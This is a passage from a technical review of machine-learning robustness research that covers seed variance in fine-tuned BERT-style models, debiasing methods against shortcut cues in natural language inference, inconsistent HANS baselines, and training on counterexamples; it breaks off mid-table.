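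Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. With the spread that Bhargava and colleagues found, detecting a gain of 2.5 points on HANS takes about 40 runs of each kind. If a remedy raises accuracy on the swapped pairs from 19% to 90%, a few runs of each kind are enough.

Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 points between training runs of BERT-base on AddSent. If that applies to Yeh and Chen's experiments, their gain of 3.5 points is too large to be luck, even though they reported the best of at least three runs. However, the two papers seem to score the test differently, since ordinary BERT-base gets 63.7 in one and 51.0 in the other.

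Luck could also explain some failures to transfer. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models, the correlation between HANS and any of the other stress tests was at most about 0.2, so a run that happened to do well on HANS was not much more likely to do well on the others. If a paper reports a gain on HANS from one lucky run, and others then find no gain on a second test, the remedy may have taught the model nothing, even though it may look as if it taught the model something narrow.

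### Are newer models steadier?

More pretraining helped in some respects. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. These models also did much better on the lexical overlap pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.0 for RoBERTa-large and 1.8 for BERT-large. But on numerical reasoning, RoBERTa-large's results varied the most of the eight models.

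*Avey-B* (2026) compares several BERT-style models on standard tests, with ten seeds per setting. Among the base-sized models, RoBERTa (2019) varied least overall. The newer ModernBERT had good median scores but was unstable on several tests. BERT occasionally scored very badly, and its standard deviation on QQP was 8.2 points. So even in-distribution scores are not always as stable as they were on MNLI.

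*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a DeBERTa-based detector of machine-written text whose accuracy over five seeds averaged 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The test set was a held-out part of an existing benchmark, which is closer to MNLI's development set than to HANS. The 100 BERTs also varied little on MNLI, so this result doesn't show that the detector would be as stable on a test like HANS.

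Much larger models can still show the original pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion parameters. Across six seeds, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on recordings from another source. The seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could not affect results by setting the starting weights of an added layer, as it could with BERT. Doubling the training data to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers.

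Ginjala and colleagues also calculated how many training runs such comparisons need. For one measure, they need 94 runs per system, which the researchers described as "more than anyone will train".

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs that differed only in their seed, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that they tried. The researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three models still reasoned in Greek every time, and at similar length.

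How much the seed matters therefore depends on the size of the effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several language models five times each on the same data, with different seeds, and measured how often they gave harmful answers. A Llama model with one billion parameters varied most, scoring between 0.73 and 0.82 on harmfulness. But fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, and a spread of 0.09 doesn't put that finding in doubt.

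## Debiasing against a known cue: gains on one test, losses on others

Researchers who know which cue misleads a model can change its training so that it learns less from examples that follow the cue. Such methods have raised BERT-base's score on HANS by 7 to 13 points. Several also lower scores on tests built around other cues, and the baseline scores used to measure the gains differ by up to 17 points between papers.

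### Three uses for a bias-only model

The methods start with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that can use the cue but little else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer built one for word overlap in 2019. Its only inputs are a few measurements of the sentence pair, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. For hypothesis-only cues, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) trained RoBERTa-base on the hypothesis alone, and the model correctly labelled 60.4% of the mismatched half of MNLI. The paper's third bias-only model used only the lengths of the two sentences and scored 41.3%, about six points better than always giving the most common label.

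Reweighting makes a training pair count for less if the bias-only model can already solve it. If $b_i$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of pair $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the main model's usual loss on that pair, the loss for a batch is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}.$$

If the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, a pair labeled entailment gets a weight of 0.1, and a counterexample, labeled non-entailment, gets 0.9. With two labels, this balances the cue exactly if the bias-only model's probabilities match the data. For the 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and the 261 that contradict it, such a model would give entailment a probability of 0.892. The supporting pairs would then have a total weight of 2,158 × 0.108, or 233, and the counterexamples 261 × 0.892, also 233, so overlap would no longer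 predict the label among these pairs.

A product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training. If $p$ and $b$ now stand for the main and bias-only models' probabilities over all the labels, the combined prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

which multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training computes the loss from $\hat{p}$ but adjusts only the main model. Suppose there are two labels, the bias-only model gives entailment 0.9, and the main model, early in training, gives it 0.5. The product gives it 0.9. If entailment is correct, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the main model has little to gain from changing. If entailment is wrong, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.69 in both cases, so here the counterexamples drive the learning.

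These counterexamples also keep influencing the main model's training for longer. The bias-only model favors the wrong label by nine to one, so the main model has to give the correct label a probability of 98.8% before the product gives it 90%. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the bias-only model. A variant called Learned-Mixin also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example.

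Both methods nearly discard the examples that follow the cue, which make up most of the data and can teach other things as well. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to keep them in use. They first fine-tune a teacher model in the ordinary way. If the teacher gives label $j$ a probability of $q_j$, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of $\beta$, the new target for label $j$ is

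$$s_j = \frac{q_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k q_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

A second copy of the model then learns to reproduce these targets. With two labels, if the teacher assigns 95% probability to the correct one, its target is 57% when $\beta$ is 0.9 and 93% when $\beta$ is 0.1. The target for an example that follows the cue therefore still favors the correct label, but only weakly.

The second model can learn the teacher's errors, because the formula starts from the teacher's answer instead of the true label. If the teacher follows the cue and wrongly assigns 95% probability to entailment on a counterexample, $\beta$ is still 0.1, and the second model learns to predict entailment with 93% probability. The method therefore needs a teacher that has fitted most of the counterexamples in its training data, and BERT-base fits them only after much longer training than usual.

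Confidence regularisation did about as well on HANS as the product of experts. Utama and colleagues report accuracies of 61.1% for ordinary BERT-base, 64.9% for Learned-Mixin, 69.1% for confidence regularisation and 69.2% for the product of experts. Almost all of the gain from confidence regularisation came from subsequ pairs, where accuracy rose by 14 points, and constituent pairs, where it rose by nine. On lexical overlap pairs, accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

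They also applied the three methods to hypothesis-only cues. The last column of the table covers the matched-test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Method | MNLI matched test | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Learned-Mixin | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.1% | 78.3% |

Learned-Mixin gained 2.4 points on the hard examples but lost 5.1 on the whole test, so it must have lost much more on the easy ones. Confidence regularisation gained half as much as product-of-experts on the hard examples but lost much less on the whole test. Utama and colleagues report HANS scores only for models debiased against overlap, and hard-example scores only for models debiased against hypothesis cues, so we can't tell from their results whether debiasing against one cue affects a model's reliance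 on the other.

### Nine scores for each remedy

Liu and colleagues ran that comparison by debiasing BERT-base against word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length, using both reweighting (RW) and a product of experts (PoE) for each. They trained all the models on MNLI and evaluated them on the same tests. Each score is the median of three runs.

| Test | Ordinary | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
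|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI examples | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Misleading word pairs | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
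| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| General average | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The first two rows test for hypothesis-only cues. The surface-pattern set contains MNLI examples in which a pattern typical of one label appears with another. "Misleading word pairs" contains examples in which single words, or pairs of words across the two sentences, suggest the wrong answer. "Word relations" tests synonyms, antonyms and similar relations. "Swapped sentences" switches the premise and the hypothesis, and a contradiction must remain a contradiction. The general average covers four NLI datasets not designed around a particular cue.

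The product-of-experts model debiased against overlap gained 7.2 points on HANS and 2.2 on word relations, but scored lower than ordinary BERT on the other seven measures. Its largest loss was 3.8 points on the surface patterns. That is about 14 of the set's roughly 370 examples, so the loss might not recur on a new sample. The fall in the general average, from 58.0 to 56.6, is smaller but harder to dismiss, because all six debiased models scored below ordinary BERT on that average.

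Liu and colleagues conclude that each remedy helps on the test for its own cue. The gain is clear for overlap but half a point or less for length. For hypothesis-only cues, reweighting gained 0.4 and 0.8 points on the two relevant tests, but product of experts lost 0.4 and 0.9, which contradicts their conclusion.

The strangest result came from reweighting against sentence length, which gained 0.4 points on the length stress test but lost 6.9 on HANS and 3.2 on MNLI. It would have looked like a small success if judged by the length test alone.

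Using a larger model worked better than debiasing. Ordinary BERT-large scored 70.4% on HANS in the same experiments, close to the best debiased BERT-base. It also beat ordinary BERT-base on every other measure for which Liu and colleagues give both scores, including the general average (60.2).

### How removing one cue can expose another

A model may get an example right because one cue offsets another that points to the wrong answer. If a remedy removes the helpful cue, the model follows the misleading one and gets the example wrong. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a simple linear classifier. A cue that agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples gets a weight of $\ln(\rho/(1-\rho))$. The same formula gives the weight of the example's real content, which can also occasionally mislead. The classifier is right if the weights pointing to the correct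 label add up to more than those pointing away from it.

In one of Alavi's simulations, the real content indicates the correct label 80% of the time, and three cues agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The table shows the totals for examples where only the second cue points to the wrong label.

| | No cue removed | First cue removed | First and second removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real content | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
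| First cue | +2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cue | −1.99 | −1.99 | 0 |
| Third cue | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Total | +2.74 | −0.20 | +1.79 |

Removing the first cue turns correct answers into errors, even though the second cue is unchanged. Removing both cues corrects these errors. Alavi also proves that, in this model, removing more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group of examples. Accuracy falls only on groups that the cues had helped by accident.

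This could explain why treating length hurt BERT on HANS, if length had been pointing away from entailment on some of the pairs where overlap points towards it. Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but Alavi has a similar result for BERT-base with a different method. A program learned which kinds of rewriting most disturbed BERT's answers and added rewritten examples to the training data. In every run it started by making hypotheses wordier, and HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6%. It recovered to 62.3% once the program had added other kinds of rewriting. (Most of Alavi's experiments concern images. The paper also discloses the use of AI tools for much of the work, including the theory, the proofs and the code, so independent checks would be welcome.)

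### Combining remedies

If treating one cue exposes another, the obvious next step is to treat several at once. Liu and colleagues tried this in three ways with their three bias-only models. The first multiplied the three weights that reweighting gives each training pair, the second put all three bias-only models into one product of experts, and the third trained the three reweighted models separately and combined their predictions.

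| Test | Ordinary | Multiplied weights | One large product | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI examples | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Misleading word pairs | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
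| General average | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights produced the lowest HANS score of any method in the study. The reason may be that a pair that contradicts one cue gets very little weight if it fits the others. Suppose the overlap model gives a pair's correct label a probability of only 0.1, but the other two bias-only models each give it 0.9. The pair's weight is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.9), or 0.009. If all three models instead gave each of the three labels equal probability, the weight would be (2/3)³, or 0.30, over thirty times as much.

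The ensemble did much better, gaining 8.7 points on HANS. Its only loss was half a point, on misleading word pairs. But it uses three networks, so it should be compared with an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs, which Liu and colleagues don't include. A different experiment of theirs provides a rough substitute. Combining three copies of RoBERTa-large, trained on four datasets, lowered the HANS score from 79.6% to 77.5%, while combining RoBERTa-large with two other kinds of model raised it to 80.1%. Ensembling alone therefore doesn't reliably raise HANS scores, although this is weak evidence about BERT-base, which has more room to improve.

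The general average also barely changed, at 58.1 compared with 58.0. Even the best combination improved BERT's results on the tests built around cues but not on NLI datasets in general.

### Who chooses the settings, and with what data

Some of these methods have settings that control how strongly they discourage the model from relying on the cue. The in-distribution score is a poor guide for choosing these settings because it is usually higher with weaker debiasing, and Utama and colleagues point out that most out-of-distribution datasets have no separate development set. Researchers are therefore tempted to tune on data similar to the test set. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer acknowledged doing so in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020).

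*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) shows how knowing a robustness test's design can inflate scores for models that answer questions about pictures. The standard robustness test in that field changes how often each answer occurs, so that answers common in training are rare in the test. Researchers who know this can build a model that scores well by avoiding the common training answers. For some types of question, very simple methods, including one that answers at random, beat the best published systems.

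The product of experts and confidence regularisation, as Utama and colleagues use them, have no such setting, and Liu and colleagues chose their models using only in-distribution data. This rules out the most direct way the test could influence the method. But the bias-only model for overlap checks whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of it. These are two of the three heuristics that define HANS, so anyone who designs such a model has in effect used the test, even if they tune nothing afterwards.

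### Debiasing without naming the cue

A fairer test would use a method whose designer doesn't specify the cue. Two papers from 2020 create a bias-only model by limiting an ordinary one, on the theory that a weak learner picks up the easy shortcuts first. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych) trains it on a small sample of the data, while *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh and colleagues) uses a very small network. Both report that much of the improvement on challenge sets remains even though the method targets no particular cue.

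Alavi compared this kind of product of experts with one that uses the hand-made overlap features, with three BERT-base runs for each. The table also includes Just Train Twice, which trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. The columns for entailed pairs are calculated from the overall and non-entailed scores, since HANS is split evenly between the two labels.

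| Method | MNLI matched | HANS | Non-entailed | Entailed (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% | 98% |
| Product, overlap features | 83.3% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 81% |
| Product, weak learner | 82.5% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 90% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7% | 58.3% | 33.8% | 83% |

The weak learner's gain of 0.8 points on HANS is within the variation between runs. Both methods without a named cue got more non-entailed pairs right but more entailed pairs wrong, largely because they answered "entailment" less often.

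Even the product with overlap features lost 17 points on the entailed pairs. Its net gain of 10.8 points is real, but a simpler method might achieve some of it. A useful control would be an ordinary BERT with a higher confidence threshold for answering "entailment".

The overlap product does less well on Alavi's other tests. Language models rewrote MNLI pairs in twelve ways that should leave the label unchanged, such as by changing names or style. Ordinary BERT changed its answer on 10.9% of these rewrites, the overlap product on 11.8% and the weak-learner product on 12.6%. The differences are small but exceed the spread between runs, and they go in the wrong direction for methods meant to make a model more robust.

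*UNMASK* instead uses a language model to find the cues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read MNLI examples without their labels and proposed cues, each as a line of code that checks whether an example contains it. After statistical filtering, ten remained, including three versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a cue while preserving the label. This reduced the probability given to the label associated with the cue for nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa.

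Training BERT-base in a product of experts with a bias-only model built on the confirmed cues raised its HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a version that also reweights the examples reached 65.0%. The debiased scores have standard deviations of 4.1 and 4.4 points over three runs, so the difference between the two versions is too small to be meaningful. The gain over ordinary BERT is much larger than the uncertainty in the difference between the averages, which is about 2.5 points. Most of the variation comes from the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, on which the first version averages 54% with a standard deviation of 19 points.

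Some gains also transferred. On neutral MNLI pairs that contain a negation, the worst group for ordinary BERT, accuracy rose from 62% to 71% with the first version and 73% with the second, though the group has only 87 examples. One set of automatically discovered cues thus helped against both overlap and negation, although the method treated both cues. On SNLI, which shares many of MNLI's cues, the first version scored 80.2% and ordinary BERT 80.1%.

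GPT-4o may have recalled these cues rather than discovered them. Its training data may well include the papers that describe MNLI's artifacts, and its prompt gave "set intersection for word overlap" and length ratios as examples of what a cue could check. In a similar task, Alavi asked a smaller language model how pairs that were easy for BERT differed from hard ones in wording, length, structure, style or topic, and it never proposed word overlap. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the examples in GPT-4o's prompt mattered.

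The best method in *UNMASK* also depends on the task. One dataset contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and models are scored on the combination of label and demographic group where they do worst. Freezing BERT and retraining only its last layer on balanced data raised this score from 59% to 72%, while the product of experts reached 66%. On NLI, the same last-layer method lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points and did not improve robustness. *UNMASK* suggests that retraining one layer can't undo cues that are spread across three labels and depend on sentence structure.

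### What remains inside the model

A debiased model may still represent the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained small classifiers to detect known cues from a model's internal vectors. The cues were easier to extract from debiased models than from ordinary ones, and the more strongly a method debiased a model against a cue, the easier that cue was to extract.

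The training targets help explain this result, which Mendelson and Belinkov call counterintuitive. Confidence regularisation trains the model towards 57% confidence on an example that follows the cue and 93% on one that doesn't. A model can only hit both targets if it can tell the two kinds of example apart, so the method directly rewards detecting the cue. The product of experts doesn't set such targets, but a model that has to treat overlapping sentences differently still benefits from detecting the overlap.

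An experiment in *UNMASK* used a mathematical projection to delete the cues from BERT's final vectors. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. On HANS, scores on the non-entailed pairs rose to between 34% and 50%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs dropped to 72%, and overall accuracy reached only 57%. Information about shared words is apparently too useful for ordinary inference to discard, so a cue's presence in a model isn't a fault in itself.

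Whether the cue changes the model's answers matters more, but even that doesn't determine how the model will score. *UNMASK* removed the cues from test examples to measure their effect on BERT's predictions. Last-layer retraining had reduced that effect by 62%, and the product of experts had reduced it by 52%, with a large spread. Yet only the product of experts improved much on HANS. A model that relies less on a cue avoids one source of error, but to do well on HANS it still has to work out who did what to whom.

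### The same baseline, nine times

All these gains are measured against ordinary fine-tuned BERT-base, and papers report widely different HANS scores for that model. The table lists its score after training on MNLI and, for papers that tested one, the score of the best single debiased model (product of experts or otherwise).

| Source | Ordinary BERT-base | Best debiased BERT-base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
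| Min and colleagues | 52% | – | – |
| *UNMASK* | 52.4% | 65.0% | 12.6 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, library code | 54% | – | – |
| McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen | 55% | – | – |
| Alavi | 59.0% | 69.8% | 10.8 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1% | 69.2% | 8.1 |
| Tu and colleagues | 62.5% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 63.8% | 71.0% | 7.2 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own code | 69% | – | – |

The baseline scores span 17 points, more than any gain from debiasing. Across the four papers that tested debiasing, the gain is smaller where the baseline is higher. This is partly arithmetic, since the gain is the debiased score minus the baseline, but the debiased scores are also closer together than the baselines. The best debiased model in *UNMASK* scores only about a point higher than the ordinary BERT of Liu and colleagues, and four points lower than the one Bhargava and colleagues trained with their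 own code. An ordinary BERT-base trained with that code comes within two points of the highest debiased score in the table.

Training time probably accounts for some of the differences. *UNMASK* lists five epochs in batches of 1,024 examples, or about 1,900 updates to the model. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is set to rise gradually over the first 2,000 steps. If a step means an update, training ended before the learning rate reached its full value. Too little training would hardly affect MNLI scores but, as Tu and colleagues' longer runs suggest, could lower HANS scores.

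The comparisons within each paper still show that debiasing helps a BERT with a given amount of training. They don't show how much it would add to the best ordinary BERT anyone has trained, and a 7-point gain over a 64% baseline may be worth more than a 13-point gain over 52%. The missing experiment would train a product of experts with Bhargava and colleagues' code, starting from a 69% baseline.

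## Training on counterexamples and counterfactual pairs

Debiasing gives more weight to the few counterexamples already in a dataset. Researchers can also add new ones by taking them from a challenge set, generating them with a program or paying people to write them. These additions usually raise scores on tests built in the same way. Whether they help on other tests seems to depend on how varied they are.

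### Inoculation

A low score on a challenge set may mean that the training data lacked some kind of example, or that the model can't learn from such examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell which in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They take a model trained on the original dataset and fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples. They stop when its score on the original development set has not improved for five epochs, then test it on held-out examples from both the original and challenge sets.

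| Original test | Challenge test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high | Score rises to about the same level | The original data lacked such examples |
| Score stays high | Score stays low | The model can't learn them |
| Score falls | Either | The two datasets conflict |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" fine-tuned four models that predate BERT on small numbers of challenge examples, drawn from five of the NLI stress tests by Naik and colleagues and from Jia and Liang's distractor passages. Depending on the test, the gap between original and challenge performance closed, the gap remained, or performance on the original data fell. On the negation test, and on a similar one that attaches "and true is true" to the hypothesis, fine-tuning ESIM on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap without lowering its accuracy on MNLI. Spelling errors remained difficult, even for a version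 of ESIM that reads individual letters.

On the numerical reasoning test, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's whole performance gap but substantially lowered its MNLI score. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and three simple rules solve over 80% of the test without it. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. On the distractor passages, training on 400 examples closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD, probably because the model had learned to ignore the last sentence.

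The first outcome also needs careful interpretation, because every hypothesis in the negation test ends with "and false is not true". A model can recover by ignoring that phrase, without learning anything about "not" in other sentences. The held-out challenge examples also contain the phrase, so testing on them can't show whether the model has learned more than to ignore it. Inoculation is therefore more useful for finding out what a test measures than for fixing a model.

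*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third outcome for RoBERTa-large, a BERT-style model, on inference from tables of facts. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on altered examples but worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) proposes changes to the method for question answering, to address the worry that inoculated models overfit to quirks of the challenge set.

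### Paraphrases and word order

PAWS, on which Tu and colleagues' QQP-trained models scored about 40% at best, also has its own training data. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it because QQP contains only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. They used a program to swap words or phrases of the same type, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and kept the results that a language model scored as natural enough. They also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly gives true paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the final 108,463 pairs are those on which at least four agreed, plus others whose labels follow from these judgments.

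Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions to the QQP training data raised BERT-base's accuracy on such pairs from 33.5% to 85.0%, while its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A model that mostly ignores word order gained only one point on PAWS, so matching vocabulary isn't enough to classify the pairs.

BERT's 51-point gain looks less dramatic when compared with the accuracy of a constant answer. About 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" gets about 31% right, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" gets about 69% right. BERT started close to 31% and finished 16 points above 69%. The Decomposable Attention model gained 34 points but reached only 67.4%, which is still below the 69% baseline.

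Zhang and colleagues measured transfer between Quora and Wikipedia using DIIN, an older model that did nearly as well as BERT. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are high when a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. A random ranking would score about 31 on the Quora pairs and 44 on the Wikipedia pairs.

| Added to QQP training data | PAWS from Quora | PAWS from Wikipedia |
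|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| 11,988 Quora pairs | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| 49,401 Wikipedia pairs | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| The same Wikipedia pairs and 30,397 more with swapped words | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| Quora pairs and the first 49,401 Wikipedia pairs | 87.0 | 93.4 |

Training on one source and testing on the other gave a little over half the improvement of training on the test's own source. Adding the extra Wikipedia pairs raised this share to 84% on the Quora test. These pairs may have helped because they were made by word swapping, as all the Quora pairs were, and not only because they added more data. Every test in the paper comes from QQP or PAWS, so the results show transfer to new topics and styles, but not to sentences in which word order matters in other ways.

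### Swapping subjects and objects

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's suspicion that BERT represents the relevant syntax but hasn't learned from MNLI to use it. If they are right, training on a few examples of one construction should improve how BERT handles several, whereas otherwise it would have to learn each construction separately.

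Researchers used a program to swap the subject and object in MNLI hypotheses that had both. For example, it paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. The program also made passive versions of sentences, some that kept the original meaning (entailment) and some that reversed the roles (non-entailment). The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to MNLI's training data, using one transformation or a mixture of the two.

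Swapping alone gave the largest gain on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. With 1,215 pairs, BERT-base's mean accuracy over 15 runs was 73%, up from a mean of 28% for the 100 BERTs. This gain is far larger than chance differences between runs would produce. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

On HANS as a whole, however, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%, because BERT now rejected many correct entailments.

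| HANS pairs | MNLI only | With 1,215 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Non-entailed: prepositional phrase | 41% | 89% |
| Non-entailed: relative clause | 33% | 83% |
| Non-entailed: passive | 1% | 13% |
| Non-entailed: all subsequence pairs | 5% | 23% |
| Non-entailed: all constituent pairs | 13% | 18% |
| Entailed: passive | 100% | 67% |
| Entailed: all subsequence pairs | 99% | 85% |
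| Entailed: all constituent pairs | 99% | 97% |

Accuracy on some of the non-entailed pairs hardly changed. On pairs with a premise like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and a hypothesis like "The athletes saw the author", it went from 1% to 3%. Even adding 1,215 passive pairs to the training data left accuracy on the non-entailed passives at 1%.

Min, McCoy and colleagues interpret the gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses as evidence that BERT already represented the relevant syntax. They suspect that it represents passives less well. Much of the pattern also fits a cruder rule of rejecting any hypothesis that reorders the premise's words. Every swapped training pair supports this rule. It would help with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, where the order changes, but not with subsequence or constituent pairs, whose hypotheses are unbroken runs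 of words from the premise.

The rule also fits both results for passives. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", but the shared words are in the same order, so the rule wouldn't reject it. The entailed passives do change the order, and accuracy on them fell by 33 points. But the rule can't explain all the results. BERT still accepted two thirds of the entailed passives, and its accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order doesn't change.

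Training on a mixture of 405 swapped and passive pairs gave a smaller gain on the non-entailed overlap pairs (to 64%) but a higher overall HANS score (65%). BERT still correctly labeled 92% of the entailed overlap pairs. The mixture includes passives that reorder the words without changing the meaning, and such examples would discourage the crude rule.

### Editing an example to change its label

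A program can only generate the counterexamples that its programmers thought of. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid people to edit existing examples so that the label changed, without unnecessary changes. One negative film review contains the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10. In the edited, positive version, "worst" becomes "wildest" and the rating becomes 8 stars.

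The words "sports movie" now occur in one negative and one positive review, so they no longer predict the label. In the original reviews, "horror" was a sign of a negative review and "romantic" of a positive one. Combining the original and edited reviews removed both associations.

The method worked well for reviews. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half edited, and tested it on text from other sources.

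| Test | Original reviews | Original and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gains of about four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are evidence of real transfer, because nobody edited those texts. Performance on ordinary film reviews fell by less than two points.

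For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues took about 1,700 SNLI pairs and had workers write a new premise and a new hypothesis for each of the two labels a pair did not have. BERT trained on the resulting 8,300 pairs scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Its score on ordinary SNLI was lower, at 73.5% compared with 77.8%. But the researchers tested these models only on SNLI and its edited versions, which workers had produced under the same instructions as the training edits.

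Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI pairs and their edited copies, then tested it on MNLI. The augmented data gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation stress test, it did worse than either. Huang and colleagues point out that edited copies repeat most of the original wording. The augmented data contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs.

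Comparing training sets of equal size is fair if editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume based on other research. In that case, someone with a fixed budget would do at least as well buying ordinary examples.

### What an edit leaves alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how careful edits to training examples can make a model worse. In its example, the premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza."

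| | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
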